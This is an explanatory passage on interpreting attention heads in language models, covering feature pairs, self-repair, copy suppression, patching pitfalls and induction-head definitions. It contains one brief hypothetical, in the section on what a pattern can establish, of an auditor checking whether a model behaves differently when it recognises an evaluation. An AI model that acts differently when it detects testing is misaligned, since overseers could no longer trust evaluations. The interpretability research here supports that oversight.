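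The simplest of these is the head, mentioned earlier, that matches vowel sounds in verse. It is a loose version of an induction head, which helps continue a sequence from earlier in the text. In one poem it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared before, so a standard score for induction heads, which counts only literal repetition, would miss this. A person might guess from the heatmap that the head responds to rhyme, and the feature pairs supported that guess. The strongest pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. On the output side, a feature for "this token is a line break" led to one for "say a line break". Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages or match "aunt" with "uncle".

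Studying a head on only one task can be misleading. Earlier research had identified another head, in an early layer, as part of the mechanism that tracks the width of a line of text, because it attends from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the head also attends from the second piece of a split word to the first, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" when the model splits the year 1776. The head's internal vectors for these three behaviours formed separate clusters, which is further evidence that it is polysemantic, meaning it does several unrelated things.

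A single attention head can perform several behaviours without mixing them up, because it can write in many directions and later components can read each behaviour separately. An MLP neuron writes along only one direction, so later components can't use its output alone to distinguish between its behaviours.

The examples with years suggested that the head attends to the "1" in any year from 1000 to 1999, and the feature pairs were consistent with this rule. Luger and colleagues then substituted one year after another into the same prompt and found that the head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Nothing in the patterns or the feature pairs had indicated this limit. The rule fitted the available examples but was wrong about untested inputs, which is the kind of error that matters most to someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour.

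Attention patterns were much less helpful for the answer-selection head. Earlier work had found that this head attends to the correct answer in multiple-choice questions and copies its label. None of the passages that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, and its attention patterns on them gave only a vague idea of what it was doing. Its internal vectors formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

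The feature pairs suggested that the head has a more general job. The key feature marks some content as relevant, the query feature indicates that the model is about to produce content of that kind, and the head copies the relevant content. This description fitted a multiple-choice question, a piece of code that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers, although each involved different features. One head could handle all three because its key weights bring together features that are nearly unrelated in the residual stream but all mean something like "this is the relevant part". When Luger and colleagues did the same analysis for the years behaviour of the line-width head, the neighbouring features were all about years.

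The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head does one thing, but they are not fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and their description of the head is too loose to test on every passage. Their caution seems right, since "attends to whatever is relevant" could fit almost any attention pattern after the fact.

### A head that looks for the odd one out

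Luger and colleagues only partly understand the fourth head. The tokens it attends from and to are mostly places, with some people and sports teams. It attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for his time at the Nets, so it doesn't seem to connect teams with their players. In sentences the researchers wrote themselves, it attended from "Europe" to "Zambia", the only country listed that is outside Europe.

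To test this properly, they generated 185 sentences of the form "[five cities] are all cities in [country]", in which one city was in a different country. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

They then found the reason in the weights. They computed the head's query vector for each country and its key vector for each city, then subtracted the average query and the average key. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of other cities. (Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to +1 for the same direction.) In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head's weights reverse the relationship. The foreign city therefore gets the attention mainly because the head suppresses attention to the country's own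 cities, which Luger and colleagues call same-set suppression. A heatmap would look the same if the head instead increased attention to foreign cities.

This describes how the head selects which tokens to attend to in text about places, but not what its output is for. Many of the passages on which the head is active also don't clearly fit the pattern.

### When an earlier head has written to the position

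The head's attention in one of those passages seemed to make no sense. The passage was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned Ivory Coast once. From "Ivory", the head attended strongly to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

The feature pairs showed why. The strongest pair had a feature for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and a feature for Zambia at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written Zambian features into the residual stream at "a", where the later head read them.

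To check this, Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, and attention to "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. Same-set suppression predicts both drops. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, higher than for Zambia but far below 0.87. So a mismatch between countries explains part of the attention, and something more specific to Ivory Coast must explain the rest.

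The same thing can happen with any head after the first layer. A head computes its attention from the whole residual stream vector at each position, and by the middle of the model that vector contains much more than the original token. A heatmap still labels the position with its original token, but that token may have little to do with why the head attends there or what it copies.

*Telling BERT's Full Story* (2020) measured how large the problem is in BERT. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer used gradients to estimate how much each vector entering a head influenced the head's output. For 90% of heads, these estimates had a correlation above 0.85 with the attention weights. But when they traced the influence back to the original words, the estimates no longer matched the weights. For example, heads in later layers attend mostly to words further on in the sentence. The vectors at those positions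 already contain information about earlier words, so the original words before and after the current one have roughly equal influence.

Attention weights are therefore a good guide to which positions a head reads from, but not to which words the information at those positions came from. This also helps explain why Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed with the gradient much better when the network processed each word separately.

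### Starting from what heads write

A researcher can study a head's output instead of its attention pattern. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the combined output of all the heads in a layer. Some of the resulting features represent a property of the surrounding text, such as "this sentence is a question". Others predict a particular next token, such as "board", because it followed the current word earlier in the text.

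They worked out which heads write each feature and inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with about 100 million parameters. The ten features were closely related to one another for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. They confirmed this for one head without using the autoencoder. That head appeared to copy digits and complete web addresses, and removing it harmed both tasks more than removing any other head in its layer.

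The method also helped distinguish two induction heads in layer 5 that had seemed redundant. Their features suggested that one needs at least two matching tokens before it acts, while the other needs only one. Kissane and colleagues tested this by replacing one of the matching tokens in passages with longer matches. The first head's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head's was still 0.43. The attention pattern was good evidence here because the researchers already had a precise hypothesis about what it should look like.

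A third result concerned sentences that mention "John and Mary" and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research found that some heads send a signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what the signal contained. The autoencoder's features suggested that the signal records whether the name came before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues altered the signal using other prompts. Prompts with new names and extra text, but the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name. Prompts that only changed "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

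Autoencoders trained on attention outputs describe what a layer writes, but not why its heads attended where they did. Kissane and colleagues list the QK circuits among the things they leave unexplained. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues make the same criticism in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic. Their example is a multiple-choice question, where the model has to attend to one of the answers. Copying that answer's label is easy, so all the interesting reasoning is in choosing which answer to attend to.

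Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that the two halves of attention, the QK and OV circuits, belong together. Features that a model learned from the movement of information between positions were easier to interpret than features learned without it, and for the most part they reconstructed the layer's output better. The two circuits can still be computed separately, as noted earlier, but training may have fitted them to each other.

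Luger and colleagues also object that each feature in these autoencoders writes in one direction, so a behaviour that can write in many directions has to be split across several features. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the type "this token comes next because it did before", one for each token. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would see hundreds of small behaviours, while the weights might show that they are all the same copying behaviour.

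### Rules that join inputs to outputs

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to describe both where a head attends and how that affects its output. They used the weights to compute how strongly an input feature at the current position draws attention to one at an earlier position, and how much the earlier feature then raises or lowers a feature of the head's output.

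If both numbers are high, the head follows a rule such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". When the current word is "speaks" and a Canadian city came earlier, the head promotes "English". Other rules depend on a word being absent. For example, "Montreal" might attract attention after "speaks" but lower the score for "English", so the output feature is active only if Montreal is not mentioned.

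Absence rules depend on competition for attention. One feature in GPT-2 Small responds when "://" appears and "com" comes later, so it looks like a detector for web addresses. But if the text contains "twitter", that token takes attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. A list of the passages that activate the feature most would show ordinary web addresses and give the reader no reason to think of "twitter". Friedman and colleagues found absence rules for over a quarter of features in the first layer. They tested these rules by inserting distracting words at the start of texts that activated a feature, and each added copy lowered the activation further.

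The analysis in HeadVis could miss this because it examines one pair of positions at a time. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that it would not detect any logic that depends on competition between positions.

Friedman and colleagues tested how well their simplest rules predicted when a feature would be active. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, though the rules did worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, because it compared the texts on which a feature was most active with texts on which it was completely inactive. Some features also need a more complicated description, such as one that is more active the more often "games" has appeared, so no single earlier word accounts for it. The method also assumes that the feature that attracts attention is the one that carries the information. A head that always attends to the previous word would break this assumption,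 because it selects the word by its position but copies information about its meaning.

### What a pattern can establish by itself

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The prompt begins with the sentence "This is an evaluation". The auditor finds a head that attends strongly to the word "evaluation" just before the model refuses a request.

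The pattern shows that, in this run, the head gave a large weight to the vector at that position. It doesn't show that the vector still mainly represents the word "evaluation", that the head copied anything substantial from it, or that the refusal depended on what it copied. Testing these claims requires examining, respectively, the features present at the position, the OV circuit's output, and the effect of intervening on the head.

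If the head had given "evaluation" no attention, the auditor could conclude that the head copied nothing directly from that position. That conclusion is firmer than any the auditor can draw from high attention, but it is very narrow. An earlier head may have copied the information to the full stop at the end of the sentence, or to an unrelated word, and the model could still be using it from there.

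Attention patterns on many passages allow a broader claim, that the head tends to attend from one kind of token to another. The auditor can easily test this hypothesis about the head's behavior on new text by writing new prompts, as Luger and colleagues did with years and cities. Even if the tests support it, the hypothesis only describes where the head attends.

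## Measuring what a component does to the output

To find out whether a model's answer depends on what a head reads, researchers measure the head's direct or total effect on the output.

### Two measurements of one head

Measuring a direct effect takes a single run of the model. The researcher computes the head's own contribution to each token's logit, as in the opening section, then subtracts the average of these contributions, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

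To measure a total effect, the researcher first runs the model on a different prompt and saves the head's output. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, replaces the head's output with the saved one, and lets all later components recompute. The total effect is the change in the right answer's logit compared with an ordinary run on the original prompt.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a small example in which the results differ. A head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. They define self-repair as the difference:

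self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

The table shows one way this could come about. The numbers for the other components are invented.

| Contribution to the right token's logit | Intact model | Head ablated |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 0.5 | 0 |
| A later head | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A later MLP layer | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Everything else | 2.0 | 2.0 |
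| Sum | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The later head contributes more than before, and the MLP layer lowers the token's score less than it did. The direct effect is the top entry in the "intact" column, and the total effect is the change in the bottom row. To see where the compensation came from, a researcher has to calculate every component's direct effect in both runs.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured direct and total effects in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. Just 45 heads and MLP layers supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. Among these, total effect tracked direct effect "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not satisfactorily explain. One head in layer 24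 had a notably large total effect. It moved information about the right answer to the last position, where that information determined which letter later heads attended to, so its causal role was much like that of head 1 in the earlier invented example.

Both measurements also depend on which outputs the researcher compares. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much a component raised the score of the right letter relative to the average score of the four letters. By that measure, a component that raises all four scores equally has no effect, even if the model would not answer with a letter without it.

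### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer in Chinchilla 7B did less damage than its direct effect suggested, even though later components also lost an input. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the leading token and now lowered it less.

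An earlier team had seen similar behaviour in GPT-2 Small and suspected it was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because they saw the behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout.

They also describe a simple model in which a component writes a value x and a later component responds to it. In one version, the later component always writes −x, so the two cancel and the output is always zero. In the other, the later component writes nothing unless x is missing, in which case it supplies x itself, so the first component normally produces the whole output. The first component has a direct effect of x and a total effect of zero in both versions, so neither measurement distinguishes them. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at what the later component does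 in the intact model, which is a question about organisation.

Rushing and Nanda extended this work to single heads and ordinary text, in models from several families. For many heads in later layers, the components after a removed head made up for part of its lost effect on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes these components overcompensated, and the correct token's score rose when a head that had been adding to it was removed. So researchers can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation result by a constant.

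Some of the repair doesn't come from a head or an MLP layer at all. Ablating a head tends to shorten the residual stream, so the final normalisation step divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no later component responds, then:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

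If the correct token has a logit of 15, the head has a direct effect of 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. That is nearly the same drop as in the example above, even though every later component here behaved as before. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. They recommend either keeping the divisor fixed or avoiding ablation with zeros, which disturbs the length of the stream most.

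Another part of the repair has been traced to small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. When the head is removed, these neurons have less to cancel. Different neurons do this on different prompts. For one head studied closely, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Rushing and Nanda think researchers can still find circuits despite self-repair. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so ablation will still identify them even if it understates their effects, although it may misclassify borderline cases. They are less sure how to classify a component that has a high direct effect but whose removal the model fully compensates for. One could call it irrelevant because the model performs as well without it, or important because it contributes directly to the output when present.

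Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair might follow from how models build up a prediction. If each layer improves on a draft prediction in the residual stream, several heads may be able to make the same improvement, and a later head will make it when an earlier one hasn't. Some heads don't seem to fit this explanation. For example, Rushing and Nanda's informal impression is that induction heads are not repaired.

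*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that layers also correct one another without any ablation. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, what each layer added to the residual stream tended to point partly against what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, so the second layer was responding to the first. The second layer reversed some directions in that contribution almost completely and strengthened others.

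They suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this. If adjacent layers do cancel each other, a layer's direct effect can include content that the next layer removes. But this cancellation can't be the general cause of self-repair, because researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 Small, and GPT-2 was one of the two model families without the pattern.

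### A head that lowers the right answer

Several early studies of GPT-2 Small found heads that seemed to make the model worse. On the tasks in question, these heads lowered the score of the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary text and found that it follows a rule with three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
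2. The head attends back to that token.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 7 attends to "love" and lowers its score, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. In the task with John and Mary from the previous section, the correct answer is a name that appeared earlier in the sentence, so when earlier heads copy it, head 7 lowers its score too. Head 7 looked harmful on that task, but it improves predictions overall by making the model less confident in the words it copies.

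McDougall and colleagues checked the rule against the head's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, if the head attended only to a given token, that token's own logit would be among the ten that the OV circuit lowered most. To test the QK circuit, they used the direction that predicts a token as the query. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head's strongest match was with that same token. These tests assume that each position holds information about only one token, which is not true of real text, so they also measured how much of the head's behaviour the rule could reproduce.

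They did this by deleting everything in the head's output that the rule doesn't cover. At each position, they kept only what the head took from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. They then compared the resulting predictions with the intact model's, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

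share explained = 1 − (divergence with only the rule left ÷ divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9% on average, and 88.1% on the 1% of text where removing the head changed the predictions most. These figures cover only the head's direct effect, though McDougall and colleagues found that most of the head's influence on the model's accuracy was direct. They also say they can't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

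The rule describes an effect, but it depends on knowing when the effect occurs. Without knowing that, a researcher would have a list of thousands of words whose scores the head sometimes lowers. The researcher also can't tell when this happens from the text alone, because the head responds to what earlier layers have predicted.

This explanation of head 7 also predicts some self-repair. If a researcher ablates the heads that copy a name, nothing remains for head 7 to suppress, so its negative contribution shrinks. In the task with John and Mary, head 7 and a similar head in layer 11 accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The rest came mainly from heads that did little in the intact model but began copying the name after the ablation.

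### Describing features by what they promote

Many descriptions of features give only the condition. The opening section described two tests that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used to compare such descriptions with ones based on effects. The input test asks whether a description predicts which sentences activate a feature, and the output test asks whether it identifies text that the model wrote while the feature was amplified. The descriptions came from a language model that received one of three kinds of evidence:

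- **Activating passages:** the passages that activate the feature most.
- **Projection:** the tokens with the highest and lowest scores when the feature's direction is multiplied by the unembedding matrix.
- **Amplification:** the tokens whose logits change most when the feature is held at a high value on 32 random passages.

Projection resembles a measurement of direct effect, and it needs only one matrix multiplication. Amplification resembles a measurement of total effect, because later layers can respond. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also combined all three, either by giving the language model all the evidence at once or by joining the three finished descriptions. For features from the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, the descriptions passed the tests at these rates:

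| Basis of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Projection | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Amplification | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All the evidence at once | 66.6% | 64.9% |
| Three descriptions joined | 57.7% | 66.9% |

For features from Gemma's MLP layers, descriptions based on activating passages scored 35.1% on the output test, barely better than the one-third expected from guessing. But output-based descriptions did not always have an advantage. On the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions based on activating passages scored 71.8%, about the same as those based on amplification and better than those based on projection.

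To see why combining the evidence helped, Gur-Arieh and colleagues read and compared two descriptions of each of 100 Gemma features, one based on activating passages and the other on projection. The two were similar for 41% of features. For 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23% the projection-based description gave a more general version of the same concept. For the remaining 13% they had no clear relation. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a feature whose two aspects fit together. It responds to words for events, such as "election" and "inauguration", and promotes words for periods of time, such as "day" and "year". Together these suggest phrases like "election year".

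They think the format of the combined descriptions also mattered. A longer description gives a model more material for writing sentences that might activate the feature, while a short one is easier to match with a text. Joining three descriptions also helps because the result can pass each test using whichever part is relevant, so a good score doesn't require understanding how the trigger and the effect are connected. Pooling the evidence improved results on the input test, which is more interesting because it suggests that knowing what a feature promotes helps to work out what activates it.

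An experiment with "dead" features supports this. No passage in a reference dataset activates these features, so the usual method can't describe them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts using the tokens that such features promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features they tried, but only 9% of the dead MLP features.

### Causal relevance and causal role

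If intervening on a component changes the output, the component is causally relevant, meaning the behaviour depends on it somehow. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that this does not establish the component's causal role, because different roles can produce the same result.

Research on zebra finches provides an example. Briefly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts the bird's singing immediately. If researchers destroy the region permanently, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers. The sudden loss of the region's signals also disrupts the circuits that receive them, so the immediate damage partly reflects how those circuits react. The first experiment alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the bird can't sing without the region.

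Ablating an attention head is more like briefly silencing a brain region than permanently damaging it, because the network has no chance to retrain. But later components can still compensate within the same run, so a single change in the logit may combine the ablation's disruption of those components with their compensation for it.

Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is thought to perform and working out what else should follow. A good hypothesis predicts which later quantities should change after an intervention, when and in what direction, and which should stay the same. The copy-suppression rule does this well. It predicts that the head should suppress less when earlier heads stop copying, and McDougall and colleagues found that it does.

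Comparing several interventions can also reveal how components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues cite a study of mice that had to remember, through a delay, which movement to make. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity quickly returned to the pattern it would have had without the silencing. When they silenced the area in both halves, the activity didn't recover before the delay ended. Each half could evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. The equivalent in a network would be to ablate an attention head together with the components suspected of replacing it.

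### Quirke's four tests

Researchers often combine several kinds of evidence before assigning a role to a head. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked how much such a combination establishes. He studied heads in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) on five kinds of short problem: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. He used four tests:

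- **Necessity:** does ablating the head damage one kind of problem more than the others?
- **Decodability:** can a simple classifier read from the head's activation which kind of problem or operation the prompt contains?
- **Same-prompt repair:** after ablation, does putting back the head's original activation undo the damage?
- **Transfer:** does moving the activation to a prompt that asks for a different operation make the model perform the operation from the first prompt?

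Qwen's performance on clock times seemed a promising case. Ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of problem was 0.486 nats. The activations also contained readable information about the task. For the leading head, restoring the activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%. This suggests that the head acts while the model is reading the question.

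To test whether the head determines if the model adds or subtracts, Quirke put the head's activation from a prompt about adding times into a matched prompt about subtracting them. The log-probability of the answer to the addition problem rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. On its own, this increase looks like a successful transfer of addition.

In the control, the activation came from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the prompt receiving it, so there was no new operation to transfer. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer still rose by 1.338, and the log-probabilities of various other candidate answers rose too. The head was therefore not specifically carrying an instruction to add. Quirke thinks it was carrying broad information about the prompt.

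He reports the same dissociation in representative examples from all three models. In eight of these examples, restoring the activation at the prompt positions repaired at least 80% of the damage, but none passed the transfer test. In the new prompt, the activation had almost no effect, moved the answer the wrong way, or did no better than the controls.

A ninth example shows that testing only whether a component is necessary can mislead. Ablating one Qwen head seemed to damage arithmetic in particular, but restoring the head at the prompt positions repaired only 0.02 of the damage. The head was needed mainly while the model produced the answer. When Quirke let the model generate text more freely, the damage from ablating the head was not specific to arithmetic.

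These results have important limits. Quirke ran the full transfer test with its controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, and this part of the study lacks complete statistical intervals. Each problem type had only 25 items with fixed wording. He tested only selected heads, so an MLP layer, a direction in the residual stream or several heads together could still carry an instruction to add.

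It is also unclear whether the method would have detected such an instruction. In Qwen, adding a known task direction (a "function vector") raised success on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt didn't specify the task. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task, and the transfer tests also had to override an explicitly specified task. Quirke also trained a tiny transformer on addition and subtraction from three random starting points. Only one of the three developed a compact internal signal for the operation, and in that one his method could override the prompt, with a success rate of 0.94 compared with 0.33 for the best control. He concludes that the four kinds of evidence don't always occur together, and doesn't claim that the models have no transferable signal for the operation.

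Transfer is also a demanding test for some roles. The copy-suppression head would fail it, although copy suppression is a good description of its role. The head's output depends on what earlier layers have predicted in a particular text. If someone moved that output from the "love and war" sentence into an unrelated one, it would still lower the score of "love", which would be useless there. Failing the test therefore counts against the claim that a head carries a portable instruction, but not against every claim about its role.

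### Patches that use a dormant pathway

Quirke's main tests replaced a head's whole activation. Researchers often patch a single direction instead, hoping to change one property without affecting the rest. Such a patch can change the output as expected even if the model never uses that direction for that purpose. Quirke cites a 2023 paper by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, which showed that the patch can work through a dormant pathway, one that plays no part in the behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

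Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 when a text is about the past and −1 when it is about the present, but no later component uses it. The second number could make later components raise the score of "was", but it is 0 on all ordinary text, so this pathway is dormant.

The activation is (1, 0) for a text about the past and (−1, 0) for one about the present. Replacing the whole of the second activation with the first changes only the number that nothing reads, so the output stays the same. Now suppose a researcher patches only the diagonal direction, (1, 1). Along this direction, what counts is the sum of the two numbers, which is 1 for the past and −1 for the present. To bring the sum from −1 up to 1 by moving along the diagonal, the patch has to add 1 to both numbers:

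(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the score of "was" rises. The patch has combined a number that tracks the tense but has no effect on the verb with another that affects the verb but does not track the tense. The researcher could wrongly conclude that this is where the model stores the tense and uses it to choose a verb. A method that searches for the direction with the strongest effect could easily select this diagonal direction.

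A successful patch can still be useful evidence if researchers rule out a dormant pathway. One check is to replace the whole activation as well. If that does nothing while patching one direction inside it has a large effect, the result is suspect, though self-repair could also hide the effect of the larger patch. A more direct check is to see whether the part of the activation that later components read ever varies with the property on ordinary text. In the example that part is always 0, so it can't be how the model normally chooses between "is" and "was". Identifying which part later components read requires examining the weights.

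## Induction heads: one name, two definitions

An induction head, probably the best-known component of language models, helps a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The name has both a structural definition, which describes the connections that make this copying possible, and a behavioural one, which describes what the head does on a test input. A head can meet the behavioural definition without meeting the structural one.

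### A circuit of two heads

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Suppose a text contains token A, then token B, and later A again, as in "Marie Curie … Marie". The model should now predict B, which here is "Curie". It does so in four steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from "Curie" to the token before it. It writes into the residual stream at "Curie" that the previous token was "Marie".
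2. In the second layer, at the second "Marie", the induction head forms a query that matches positions whose previous token was "Marie".
3. The key at "Curie" contains what the first head wrote there, so the induction head attends to "Curie".
4. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it finds, which raises the logit of "Curie".

Without the first head, a search for "Marie" would find only the earlier "Marie", not the token after it. A one-layer model can't contain this circuit, because the first head has to write its output before the second head reads it.

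This definition is about the weights. The path through the previous-token head into the QK circuit should give a high score when two tokens are the same, and the OV circuit should raise the logit of whichever token the head attends to. Elhage and colleagues summarised both sets of weights by their eigenvalues, which tend to be positive when tokens raise their own scores. All the induction heads scored very high for positive eigenvalues in both sets.

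The two-head circuit is the simplest way to build an induction head, but there are others. After fixing a bug in their code, Elhage and colleagues found that two of the induction heads in this small model also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. An induction head with that input could match a longer stretch of text before copying. If a model stores positions in its residual stream, a head can also find the next token by a kind of arithmetic on positions.

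### A definition for large models

Tracing weights in this way becomes much harder in large models with MLP layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that repeats. The head must have two properties:

- **Prefix matching:** from a token in the repeat, it attends to the token that came next the first time.
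- **Copying:** its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Random tokens were chosen to exclude heads that just attend to any word that would plausibly come next. Real heads have the two properties to different degrees, so the cutoff for calling something an induction head is partly a matter of choice.

This definition is only partly about effects. Copying is a direct effect, but prefix matching is a property of the head's attention pattern. The definition doesn't specify how the head finds the right position, so any mechanism that produces the right pattern and output meets it.

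Olsson and colleagues used the definition to argue that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They studied 34 models, and in those with more than one layer, the ability improved abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. They suggested that the heads in large models also do a looser kind of copying, in which the tokens only have to be similar. For example, a head might help translate a sentence by finding the current word's equivalent in the original and predicting a translation of the word after it. For large models, they rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as "medium" and correlational.

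### Heads that pass the test but have another role

A writer can easily switch between the two definitions without noticing, for example by introducing induction heads as a circuit of two heads and then arguing that they matter by citing results about heads that passed the test on random tokens. Those results don't show how a head in, say, layer 28 of a large model finds the position it attends to. A head that uses the two-head circuit should pass the test, but so might a head that works in some other way.

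Random token sequences also have no structure except repetition. A head may do something more complicated on ordinary text and copy only when there is no grammar or meaning to use. The test can't distinguish such a head from one that only copies.

The sentences about John and Mary provide an example. After "John gave a bottle of milk to", several heads in GPT-2 Small, known as name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it. Earlier heads detect the repetition of "John" and pass a signal through a third group of heads, which turns the name movers' attention away from "John".

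Two of the name movers and two of the earlier heads are in the model's top 10% for both prefix matching and copying, so all four could count as induction heads by the behavioural definition. But on this task, the earlier heads detect the repeated name, and the name movers copy the name that was not repeated. We could know that all four heads copy random sequences without knowing that the name movers depend on the earlier heads.

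The test also gives low induction scores to some heads in GPT-2 Small that depend heavily on text much earlier in the input. It isn't clear what these heads do.

### Using the attention pattern alone

Many researchers now test only for prefix matching. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) counts the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores as induction heads. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) selects heads the same way, but calls the score a "behavioral proxy" and says that induction heads should in principle be identified "mechanistically", by which it means showing both prefix matching and copying. But Olsson and colleagues adopted those two properties as their behavioural definition because the mechanism was too hard to trace.

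Leaving out the copying test can greatly change which heads count as induction heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) scored all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on attention pattern and copying, and counted a head as an induction head if it was in the top 5% for each. The top 5% is about 51 heads, but only seven were in the top 5% for both. We would expect two or three if the properties were unrelated. So the two are related, but most heads that score in the top 5% for attention pattern don't do so for copying.

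The cutoff exaggerates this somewhat. The top 5% always contains about 51 heads, even if fewer have a strong pattern, and in the related model Llama-3-8B only about 3% of heads reach a prefix-matching score of 0.3 out of 1. But the copying half also matters in an experiment that doesn't depend on this cutoff. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training examples that promote induction heads, and a score based only on attention patterns did worse than one that included what the head writes.

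### Two candidates for few-shot learning

In few-shot learning, a prompt gives examples of a task and the model continues the pattern. After "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", it should answer "dirty". An induction head might contribute by finding what followed earlier colons, but it can't copy the answer, because "dirty" isn't in the prompt.

Todd and colleagues proposed another mechanism in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They looked for heads that strongly affect the answer, averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, and summed the averages to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without any examples.

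Todd and colleagues found these heads by their effects but also looked at their attention patterns. In the language model GPT-J, the ten most influential heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples. An induction head would attend there too, since the answers follow earlier colons. But not all ten heads showed the induction pattern on other texts with repeated tokens.

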